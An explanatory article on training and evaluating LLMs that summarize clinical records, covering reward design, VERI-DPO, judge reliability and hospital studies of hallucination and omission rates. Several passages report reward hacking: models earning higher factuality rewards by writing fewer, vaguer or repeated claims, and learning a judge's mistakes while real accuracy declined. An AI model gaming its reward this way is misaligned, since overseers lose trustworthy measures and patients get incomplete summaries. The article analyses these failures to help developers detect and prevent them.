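The loss measures how far the prediction was from what happened. Suppose a patient returned to hospital, and the predictor's best earlier attempts gave this a probability of about 70%, for a loss of about 0.36. If a new summary raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22 and the summary receives a reward of 0.14. The system then uses PPO to make similar summaries more likely.

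In records from MIMIC-IV, the AUROC for predicting readmission rose from 0.701 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.725 after reinforcement learning. Nobody had to label the summaries, because the hospital records already show what happened to each patient.

But the researchers did not check whether the summaries were faithful or what they left out, and the reward doesn't measure either. An invented detail increases the reward if it moves the prediction in the right direction. The predictor also receives the patient's diagnoses, medicines and procedures as codes, and the researchers want the summary to add to these codes rather than repeat them. A summary could therefore leave out a major diagnosis without making the prediction worse, although a doctor who reads only the summary would need it.

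The choice of outcome also determines which facts a summarizer is rewarded for including. The decision to stop apixaban could help predict the patient's next prescriptions, so a summarizer trained on that task might keep it. A small lung nodule may not affect readmission or prescriptions for years, so the summarizer might omit it. *RASPER* acknowledges that its summaries may omit relevant information or introduce inaccuracies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* found a similar weakness in another task. When training rewarded only the final outcome, the average reward could rise while the models gathered less evidence and handled high-risk cases worse.

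## Stopping training from rewarding summaries that say less

If a reward depends on how few errors a checker finds, a model can get a higher reward by writing less. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with 14 claims then has a 49% chance of containing no unsupported claims, and one with 6 has a 74% chance. A model could raise its reward a lot by dropping eight claims, without becoming more accurate.

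In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents. Most of the reward depended on whether the document supported every claim in the answer. The share of supported claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2, even though the reward included a small penalty for uninformative answers. A typical answer therefore went from about 12 supported claims to about 6. When the researchers rewarded the number of claims instead, answers became longer again late in training, but they were less accurate than under the other rewards.

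A model can also say less without shortening the summary. *Core* (2024), a paper on measuring factual precision, describes two ways to do so. The model can write vague statements that are almost certain to be true, such as "The patient received appropriate treatment", or it can repeat facts it is sure of. Summary B has 12 supported claims and one invented repeat scan, so restating eight of the supported claims could raise its claim precision from 92% to 95%.

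Rewarding a model for the number of supported claims encourages padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on general-knowledge questions with a reward for precision and a small bonus for each additional supported claim. Precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 38.3. But an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, because many of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about an immigration lawyer with one line about him and a long list of correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers replaced the bonus with a reward for relevance, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time.

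Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five methods of this kind on the same small model, with less training than the originals, and found no substantial gain from any of them. The method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per answer.

### How VERI-DPO chooses its pairs

Liu and colleagues developed VERI-DPO to stop short or vague hospital courses from winning comparisons. It works in five steps:

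1. The researchers take 72 patients from the VeriFact dataset and make 30 prompts for each, with a different selection of the patient's notes in each prompt.
2. Llama 3.1 8B writes eight candidate summaries per prompt.
3. A verifier labels each sentence of each candidate as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score, *U*, and four rules decide whether two of the candidates can form a preference pair.
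5. The researchers train Llama on the pairs with DPO.

The score is

*U* = *s* − 3*c* − 0.5*a* + 0.25 × min(*n*, 12) − 2*d* − 2*m*

Here *s*, *c* and *a* are the numbers of supported, contradicted and not-addressed claims, and *n* is their total. The variable *d* is the share of the summary that is repeated, multiplied by *n*, and *m* is the number of stock phrases about the text itself, such as "here is the summary".

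The formula rewards writing more, within limits. Up to the twelfth claim, another supported claim adds 1.25 to *U* and a contradicted one subtracts 2.75. If those are the only two possibilities, another claim raises *U* on average when it has at least a 69% chance of being supported. Under claim precision, another claim helps only if it is more reliable than the claims already in the summary.

A pair must pass all four rules:

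- The chosen summary's *U* is at least 2 points higher.
- The two summaries differ by no more than six claims.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled contradicted, and at most one that the verifier flags as contradicted with high confidence.
- The rejected summary has at least one high-confidence flag.

Of the 2,160 prompts, 1,513 (70%) produced a pair. Most of the verifier's individual flags are wrong, even the high-confidence ones, so the method relies on large differences between whole summaries. The chosen summaries averaged 0.48 claims labelled contradicted and the rejected ones averaged 4.77, though their total numbers of claims were almost equal.

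Other researchers control the pairs more simply. Chen and colleagues trained one of their comparison models only on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) paired nearly identical summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and kept a pair only if all the automatic measures scored the same summary higher. Near-identical pairs give a model little opportunity to learn brevity, but few of them contrast a summary that includes a finding with one that omits it.

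### Results under three conditions

Liu and colleagues first tested the trained model on 120 prompts from 20 patients whose records they had kept out of training. They judged its outputs with the training verifier and with GPT-4o, which they had not used in training.

| Version | Contradicted, training verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
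| Original Llama | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight drafts, picked by the verifier | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen summaries barely helped, so the comparison with worse summaries matters. VERI-DPO also did better than writing eight drafts and picking one, and after training it needs only one draft per patient.

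Contradicted claims fell by 82% when judged by the training verifier and by 45% when judged by GPT-4o. Some of the larger drop probably reflects the kinds of claims this particular verifier flags. The two judges also used different evidence, so their absolute rates aren't comparable.

The researchers then fixed every setting and ran both models on 1,000 new patients from MIMIC-IV. By GPT-4o's labels, contradicted claims fell only from 11.17% to 10.22%, and 54.4% of the trained model's summaries still contained at least one. By the training verifier's labels, the rate for the same claims halved, from 1.94% to 0.93%. For the original model, the verifier's rate was less than a fifth of its rate in the first test, while GPT-4o's had hardly changed, so the verifier may have missed many contradictions in the new records. Claims that the evidence didn't address, such as an invented repeat scan,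 fell more, from 7.16% to 4.82% by GPT-4o's labels.

Two researchers who specialize in clinical text generation and report summarization also compared 50 pairs of summaries from the first test, with the evidence in front of them and the models' names hidden. They gave 100 verdicts on each question:

| Question | VERI-DPO better | Original better | Tie or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful | 56 | 18 | 26 |
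| Keeps more medically important information | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Better draft overall | 51 | 19 | 30 |

Neither rater was a practising clinician, and the two agreed on 58 to 64% of the pairs (kappa about 0.36 to 0.41). The comparison supports the claim that the summaries became more faithful, but a hospital would want physicians to repeat it, especially the question about important information.

### Does omission explain the gains?

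Liu and colleagues argue that the model didn't improve by leaving things out. In the first test, its summaries became longer and, according to both judges, contained more supported claims, which is good evidence that the model didn't simply shorten them.

Their second argument, that the number of claims stayed the same for the 1,000 new patients, is weaker. The averages were 10.04 before training and 10.03 after, and the confidence interval for the difference is so narrow that nearly every pair of summaries must have had the same number of claims. The fixed generation settings probably kept the count at about ten. If so, we can't tell from these averages whether the model would have written less without those settings.

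The researchers base their third argument on an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what those parts contribute. They built four sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts and trained three models on each set.

| Pairs used for training | Contradicted, training verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
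| Random pairs | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| No coverage or repetition controls | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| No rules about contradicted claims | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |

Without the coverage and repetition controls, the chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims on average than the rejected ones. The models trained on them repeated themselves five times as much as those from the full method, and GPT-4o found more contradictions and fewer supported claims in their summaries. The training verifier barely detected the difference, so a developer who relied on it alone might have concluded that the controls were unnecessary. The experiment removed several controls at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

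All three arguments depend on counting claims, and a count doesn't show whether the summary includes the critical facts. The researchers also count each sentence as one claim, so a sentence can lose a detail without changing the total. A model could replace the lung nodule with a routine oxygen reading, and the summary would have the same length, claim count and share of supported claims.

Summaries A and B show what this means for training:

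| | Supported | Not addressed | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 9 | 0 | 9 + 0.25 × 9 = 11.25 |
| Summary B | 12 | 1 | 12 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 12 = 14.5 |

The formula correctly ranks Summary B higher. The pair passes three of the rules because the scores differ by 3.25 points, the summaries differ by four claims, and Summary B contains no contradicted claim. It fails the fourth because Summary A contains no contradicted claim either. VERI-DPO therefore discards the pair, and the model learns nothing from the omission of the nodule and the apixaban stop.

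The rules can even favour the omission. A third summary with all 12 relevant facts and two contradicted claims would have a *U* of 12 − 6 + 3 = 9, which is 2.25 points below Summary A's. The two summaries differ by five claims, so if the verifier flags one of the contradictions with high confidence, the pair passes every rule with Summary A as the chosen summary. Training on this pair would make the model less likely to write the contradictions, but also less likely to mention the nodule.

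Dropping the rules about contradicted claims would let the model learn from Summaries A and B. In the ablation, GPT-4o found about as many contradictions without these rules as with them, which suggests that dropping them would do little harm. But *U* would still give the nodule and an oxygen reading equal weight. With three more supported sentences about oxygen, Summary A would score 15, more than Summary B. A more direct remedy is a rule that discards any pair in which the chosen summary lacks a critical fact that the rejected one contains. Someone would first have to list the critical facts in each training record.

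### Learning the judge's mistakes

Once a developer has such a list, a judge has to decide whether each fact is in the summary, and the model will learn to exploit any mistakes the judge makes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical questions and checklists. They trained a model with one judge and compared that judge's decisions with those of three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited checklist items, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected.

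That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o mini's rewards kept rising even as the model's score on a separate health test peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a checklist item, credited things the answer didn't state, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The first mistake is less of a problem if each item states a single requirement.

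Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers longer and less accurate. These checklists gave about 90% of their weight to including something and only about 9% to avoiding errors. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they didn't. A hospital that rewards completeness to prevent omissions should therefore also penalize unsupported claims and excess length, or it may get long summaries with more errors.

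### Vacuous credit

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) studies judges that give credit for content that isn't there, which it calls vacuous credit. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway.

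To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each, one that removed everything that met the requirement but kept general statements, and one that removed only the general statements.

| Judge | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without general statements |
|---|---|---|
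| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content should have removed nearly all the credit. Some edits may have been incomplete, but that is unlikely to explain figures this high.

Vacuous credit can make training favor the worse summary. On the weighted checklist from the previous section, Summary A scores 0.62 and Summary B scores 0.92. Suppose a judge reads "amoxicillin started" and "chest X-ray showed pneumonia" in Summary A and wrongly passes the two items that Summary A fails, medication changes and findings that need follow-up. Summary A now scores 1, and GRPO raises its probability relative to Summary B's.

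Fan and Yoon's remedy is to ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each item, and to use the lowest:

credit = min(satisfied, present, supported)

The first score measures whether the summary meets the requirement, the second whether it contains the required information at all, and the third whether evidence supports that information. A judge might accept "Follow up findings as needed" as satisfying the follow-up item, even though it doesn't specify a finding. If the judge gives it 0 for presence, the credit is 0. A summary that gives the nodule's size as 90 mm contains the required information but fails on the other two scores.

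The researchers trained three small models with a system built around this check. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with GRPO and an ordinary judge. On a set of difficult health conversations, the accuracy score was 2.5 to 3.2 points higher.

Much of that gain probably doesn't come from the check. The system also rewrites unclear checklist items, changes their weights during training and rewards responses that help another model answer quiz questions. Other reinforcement learning methods without these features came within two points of its score on PubMedQA. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks but kept the rest, the score fell by 1.2 points on health conversations and by 2.6 on a dental X-ray test. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. None of the tests involved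 summarizing a record.

The check also uses the same judge for all three scores, and a judge that fails to notice something is missing once may do so again. For summaries, a developer could require the judge to quote the words it is giving credit for. A simple program can confirm that the quotation appears in the summary, but not that it meets the requirement.

### Auditing a trained model

An audit after training should compare the new model with the version from before training, on the same records and with the same settings. This procedure covers the failures described above:

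1. Choose records that played no part in training, including some from hospitals that supplied no training data. Liu and colleagues' 1,000 new patients don't meet the second condition, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital. Let each model decide how much to write, since a fixed number of sentences would hide any tendency to say less.

2. Have clinicians list the critical facts in each record before they read either summary. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) offers a manageable format, in which senior physicians name three key facts per case and ten language models vote on whether a summary contains each one. Those physicians took the facts from the original discharge summary, however, so they could miss a nodule that its writer had forgotten. The list should come from the source record, and OmitEHR, the tool by Lin and colleagues, can suggest candidates when the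 record is long.

3. Count the critical facts that training added and those it removed. If the new model includes 30 facts that the old one missed but drops 30 others, recall is unchanged, and a clinician still needs to look at the 30 it dropped.

4. Measure unsupported and contradicted claims with a judge from a different model family than the training judge, using the same evidence for both models. Amatya and colleagues found that a change of evidence source could lower measured precision by about 20 points, more than any training method raised it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to do this during training as well. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge score the same responses, and the developer tracks the gap between them.

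5. Test the judge before trusting it. Delete the nodule from summaries that mention it and count how often the judge still gives credit. It is also worth adding a sentence with no medical content, such as "The summary entails information in the document", which *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) used to test whether automatic scores can be inflated. The score shouldn't rise.

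6. Report length, number of claims, repeated claims and empty summaries next to every percentage. In one of Amatya and colleagues' tests, the precision of a model that often wrote no claims at all was 10.1% with the empty answers counted as zero, and 78.1% without them.

Developers can set limits for these measures in advance. When Liu and colleagues chose which version of their model to keep, they required its summaries to be at least 95% as long as the original model's and to contain, on average, at most half a claim fewer. A hospital could also limit the loss of critical facts, which matters more to patients than length or the number of claims.

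| Result of the audit | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors, but also fewer claims | The model avoids errors by writing less | Match the pairs by length and claim count |
| As many claims as before, but more critical facts missing | Easier facts have replaced important ones | Put critical facts in the reward or the pair rules |
| A higher score from the training judge only | The model has learned that judge's mistakes | Use an earlier version of the model or a better judge |
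| More repeated claims | The reward counts the same fact more than once | Count each fact once |
| Better results only at the hospital that supplied the training data | The model has learned local habits of writing | Train on records from more hospitals |

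## Testing a summarizer on real patients' records

An audit after training shows whether a model is better or worse than its earlier version. A hospital that plans to use the model also needs to know how the model's drafts compare with the summaries its own clinicians write for the kinds of patients they treat.

Published error rates can't replace a test on real patients' records. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The researchers tested different models, but they also chose different patients, counted different units and defined errors differently.

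### Choosing the patients

The safest sample is a random one, or every discharge in a set period, because researchers who pick cases by hand may favour tidy ones. For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 at a San Francisco emergency department. (An earlier version of the paper called the summaries discharge summaries.) GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarized the doctor's note on the visit, typically about 800 words long. Before the draw, the researchers had excluded admitted patients, and notes of 3,500 tokens or more, which would have left GPT-3.5 too little room to answer. The results therefore don't cover the longest notes, where a model has the most to leave out.

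Missing documents can also distort a sample. The Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, covered one week in April 2025, when 1,065 patients left the hospital. Only 300 of them had a finished discharge letter, and the researchers couldn't check whether these patients resembled the rest. If doctors finish simple letters first, the sample contained too many easy cases. The researchers also excluded six patients for whom the tool failed to produce a summary. A hospital should count such failures, since a doctor would have to write those summaries from scratch.

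Tests in live clinics have a similar problem when doctors evaluate only some of their notes. In a pilot at UC Davis Health, 31 physicians used a commercial scribe, a product that drafts visit notes from recorded consultations, for 7,545 notes. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), they evaluated 356 notes and rated 19 (5.3%) as containing an error that posed a serious or imminent risk. This figure overstates the rate of such errors among all the notes if doctors were more likely to evaluate notes that had annoyed them, but may understate it if they skipped evaluations on their busiest days.

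The number of patients in a test limits how low an error rate it can establish. If clinicians find no dangerous error in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With 300 summaries, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Removing identifying details from records can inflate the error rate. In the San Francisco study, the reviewers described 48 hallucinations in 42 summaries, and 15 of them were GPT-4's guesses at the removed details. Without those 15, the share of summaries with a hallucination would fall from 42% to between 27% and 33%. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem by running the model inside the hospital's own record system.

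### What a 1.47% error rate means

The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range matches the main result of *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The study is often called CREOLA, after the software in which 50 doctors marked the errors. GPT-4 drafted the visit notes mainly from PriMock57, the collection of consultations between clinicians and actors, and the study involved no real patients.

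Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
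|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators. A transcript in this study averages 110 sentences, many of them greetings, questions or small talk that no note should contain, so 3.45% isn't the share of relevant facts that the notes left out. The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission percentage is only about twice the hallucination percentage.

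In Asgari and colleagues' study, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Their conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients therefore holds only when comparing a single hallucination with a single omission.

As with error rates per claim, a low rate per sentence can still mean errors in many notes. If hallucinations occur independently, the chance of at least one in a 20-sentence note is

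1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

| Unit | Chance of at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 1.47% |
| One note of 20 sentences | 26% |
| One patient with five such notes | 77% |

Real errors aren't independent, because some consultations are harder to summarize than others. In their census of notes by three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 confirmed findings amount to about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If these errors were scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would contain at least one, but only 31.3% did. An evaluation should therefore count the affected notes directly instead of calculating their number from the error rate per sentence.

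The number of notes can also be much larger than the number of patients. The 450 notes in the CREOLA study come from 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, and the researchers reused consultations to compare prompts. In a Korean emergency study, six physicians wrote 300 notes from scratch for 50 patient cases, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. Notes about the same patient tend to share the same difficulties, so a confidence interval calculated as if each note came from a different patient will be too narrow. Fox and colleagues therefore resample whole consultations to calculate their intervals.

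Finally, the 1.47% error rate combines 18 experiments and doesn't describe any one system. The experiments tested different prompts and workflows, and they appear to include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from deliberately flawed notes. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best prompts produced three.

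### Grading severity

Most studies also grade how much harm an error could do. Williams and colleagues had a senior emergency doctor score each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential death). The average score was 0.57.

An average this low can hide the most severe errors. One summary attributed a patient's symptoms to vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The doctor scored this error 6. Two omissions scored 4. One summary didn't mention that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out the patient's measured eye pressure. Whatever the average, a hospital should report how many patients had at least one severe error in their summaries and describe each of those errors.

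In this study, omissions were slightly more harmful than hallucinations on average (0.67 against 0.42), the reverse of the CREOLA result. This may be partly because many of the hallucinations only filled in details that the hospital had removed. It may also matter that the reviewers recorded omissions by section of the summary, while the CREOLA doctors marked every relevant transcript sentence that was missing, including many minor ones.

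Only one doctor assigned the San Francisco harm scores. Using at least two scorers, including someone who receives such summaries, would be safer because a hospital doctor may not know what a general practitioner would do if a particular fact were missing.

### Comparing drafts with clinicians' summaries

The San Francisco study had no clinician-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether GPT-4 did better or worse than a doctor with the same note. The Dutch study compared two summaries of the hospital course for each of 292 patients, one written by a physician and the other generated by a GPT-4o tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair in random order, without knowing which text was which. Because both texts described the same patient, differences between patients couldn't bias the comparison.

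A summary's length can reveal whether an AI or a physician wrote it, even when the author's name is removed. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and varied little in length, while the physicians' averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians usually recognized the AI summaries. Researchers can give both kinds of summary the same layout, but making them the same length would change what is being tested. They can at least ask raters to guess who wrote each summary and report how often the guesses were right.

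The Dutch raters did not have the patients' records, so their ratings are a poor measure of faithfulness. They are a reasonable measure of how much readers would trust the summaries, since, as the researchers point out, general practitioners also read summaries without the record. No rater reported a hallucination, but without the record a rater could only spot an invented detail if it looked implausible or conflicted with the other summary. Raters could notice an omission by comparing the two summaries, but only if one of them included the missing fact.

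Even so, both raters said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the AI summaries and none of the physicians'. The median total scores were equal only because the AI summaries gained points for conciseness and lost points for completeness. A hospital shouldn't add the two scores together, since a shorter text doesn't make up for a missing treatment plan.

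The London study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (2026) by Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, instead compared two groups of patients. Each of the 1,294 hospital stays had either a clinician's summary or a draft by GPT-4o mini. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors who routinely write these documents judged the summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

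Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that the London doctors checked the summaries against the full record and scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information:

| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans | 26.8% | 51.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the team's earlier nine-case test because the sample is larger and the raters could look for facts missing from both kinds of summary. But half of the patients stayed three days or less, so the result may not hold for long admissions with much larger records. The test was also retrospective and used unedited drafts, not summaries that doctors had approved during a shift.

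A summary that doctors approve can still be unsafe as written. If doctors would approve 92% of the AI summaries and 26.2% scored 3 or higher for potential harm, at least 18% must fall into both groups. For these, the minor changes the doctors wanted may be what prevents the harm. A test should therefore record those changes as well as how many summaries the doctors would approve.

### How often clinicians leave things out

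The London figures show that clinicians' own summaries are a weak standard. Other studies also find many omissions, though they count them differently. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians' consultation notes averaged one error and four omissions each. In the newborn study by Singh and colleagues, clinicians' discharge summaries averaged 6.7 omissions per baby.

Asgari and colleagues write that their best prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for humans, but they compare the model's major errors with clinicians' errors of every size. With minor errors included, the two best prompts left 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note. Both figures are still below the four reported for clinicians, though the two research teams may not have counted omissions in the same way. When the CREOLA team applied its own method to clinicians' notes, it found slightly more hallucinations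 than in the model's notes but fewer omissions.

Direct comparisons of completeness have produced conflicting results. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* covers the notes emergency doctors write when handing a patient over to the hospital team. Scores in the table are out of 5, and higher is better.

| Document | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
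| Emergency handoff note | 4.16 | 4.00 |
| Dutch hospital course (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean emergency discharge note | 4.03 | 4.34 |

Other results are just as mixed. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by physicians and a model for 100 randomly selected hospital stays in San Francisco. JUCM reports that overall quality was similar, but the model's summaries were less comprehensive. But in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, which tested one-line descriptions of patients, physicians rated a model's summaries more complete than their colleagues'. A model that can search several notes has an advantage over a busy doctor in writing one line. It is less clear which has the advantage in a discharge summary, because the doctor also knows things that nobody wrote down.

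A hospital should therefore measure its own clinicians' omissions in the same test. As in an audit after training, it should also count the critical facts that appear in only the clinician's summary or only the model's.

### Where omissions occur

Knowing which parts of a summary are most often incomplete helps a hospital decide what to check. The studies divide summaries differently, and their percentages have different denominators:

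| Study | Most common places for omissions | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, GPT-4 | Physical examination 20%, history of the current complaint 10% | All summaries |
| CREOLA | Current problem 55%, medical history, medicines and social history 35%, explanations and plan 10% | Major omissions |
| Dutch hospital | Clinical course 50%, management plan 45%, further tests 35% | The 20 least complete AI summaries |

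The plan was often missing from summaries in the Dutch hospital but accounted for few of the major omissions in CREOLA. This is probably because doctors usually state the plan aloud near the end of a consultation, whereas a hospital team may spread it over several notes or never write it down in one place.

Some gaps come from a product's format. In the scribe census, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, and all three products made them. But all 53 findings of dropped diagnoses came from one product. In one case, the clinician had told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the advice without the diagnosis. The problem appeared with both of that product's templates. A hospital that tested a different product wouldn't have seen it.

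None of these studies has a separate category for findings that turn up by chance. A lung nodule left out of a summary would probably fall under imaging or further tests, along with routine X-rays. A hospital that wants to know how often its summarizer omits such findings has to list them from the source records before the test and count them separately.

### A tool that used 6% of the notes

In a preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated another Epic tool in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters but used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

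Hospital notes repeat a lot of text, and a recent note may contain most of what earlier ones did, so this figure doesn't mean the summaries omitted 94% of what mattered. But if a nodule is mentioned only in one old radiology report, that report could easily be among the notes the tool didn't use. A test of such a tool should check for facts that appear only once in the record, including some from early in the stay.

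The researchers built an automatic detector to check the summaries claim by claim. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven in an average summary of 60 claims. The Epic tool's rate is not directly comparable with CREOLA's 1.47%, because a sentence can contain several claims and a detector may flag claims that a doctor would accept.

The detector's accuracy is also uncertain. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, which leaves nine disagreements. If it flagged claims at the same rate in this small sample, it would have flagged about 35. The true error rate would then be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and about 15% if they were all missed errors. The range could be wider because the claims came from only five summaries.

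When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. A single summary per patient is therefore a weak test of this tool, because one draft might mention that the hospital stopped apixaban and the next might omit it. A hospital should generate several drafts for at least some patients and count how many include each critical fact.

### Why the studies disagree

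The clearest evidence about the effect of the model comes from San Francisco, where the same reviewers checked summaries of the same notes by two generations of GPT:

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 made far fewer false statements than the other model but omitted relevant information almost as often. Both models are old, and current ones may make fewer errors of either kind. But a vendor's evidence that a new model hallucinates less doesn't show that it also omits less.

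The prompt can matter as much as the model. In CREOLA, which tested GPT-4 on 25 notes with each method, one method produced 54 hallucinations and 235 omissions, and another produced 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions. But the researchers chose their best prompts after trying many on the same consultations, so the lowest rates may not hold on new consultations.

Error rates also vary with the source material. In the scribe census, the same three products made at least one confirmed error in 43.4% of notes on British primary care consultations and in 28.3% of notes on American ones. A hospital can't assume that a product's error rate at one clinic will apply at another.

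Counting rules can produce larger differences than any of these. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of their notes under different standards, the share containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The choice of denominator also explains why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this census but 54% to 86% in earlier audits. The census products had no patient record and often invented names, sexes and dates. These extra errors lowered the share that were omissions without making the notes more complete. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of the census notes, close to the 18% in the UC Davis pilot.

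The disagreement between the Dutch and London studies is harder to explain. The model probably isn't the reason, since the Dutch tool used GPT-4o and the London team used the smaller GPT-4o mini. The London team designed its prompt with clinicians, while the Dutch hospital had to use Epic's standard prompt for every department. The London raters also had the records, and the clinician-written summaries they judged may have been weaker. Separating these explanations would require running both tools on the same patients and having the same raters judge the results with the record open.

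### Who runs the test

Everyone who wrote the CREOLA study worked at the time for Tortus AI, a company that sells software for drafting clinical notes. Their article names the employer but declares no competing interests. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the doctors' method was more careful than that of many independent studies. But the article leads with error rates per sentence, which make the product look safer than rates per note would.

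These evaluations are often only partly independent. The Dutch researchers had no specific funding, and Epic had no role in the design or analysis, but it controlled the model and the prompt. Epic keeps the wording of the prompt secret, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. The London team evaluated an application it had developed. Fox and colleagues' company sells evaluation tools and may benefit when hospitals worry about errors, though the team didn't test a product of its own.

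A hospital can limit these influences by setting the sample, the units and the severity scale in writing before anyone sees the results, and by having people outside the vendor and the development team do the analysis. The purchase contract should allow the hospital to publish what it finds. Fox and colleagues could not reproduce the notes at length because of the terms of the three scribe products.

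The hospital should also record which version of the summarizer it tested. None of the three scribe companies gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so the researchers could only date the notes, and a later update may have removed some errors or added new ones. Unless the vendor announces changes to the model or the prompt, the hospital won't know when its results no longer apply.

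## Having clinicians review the drafts

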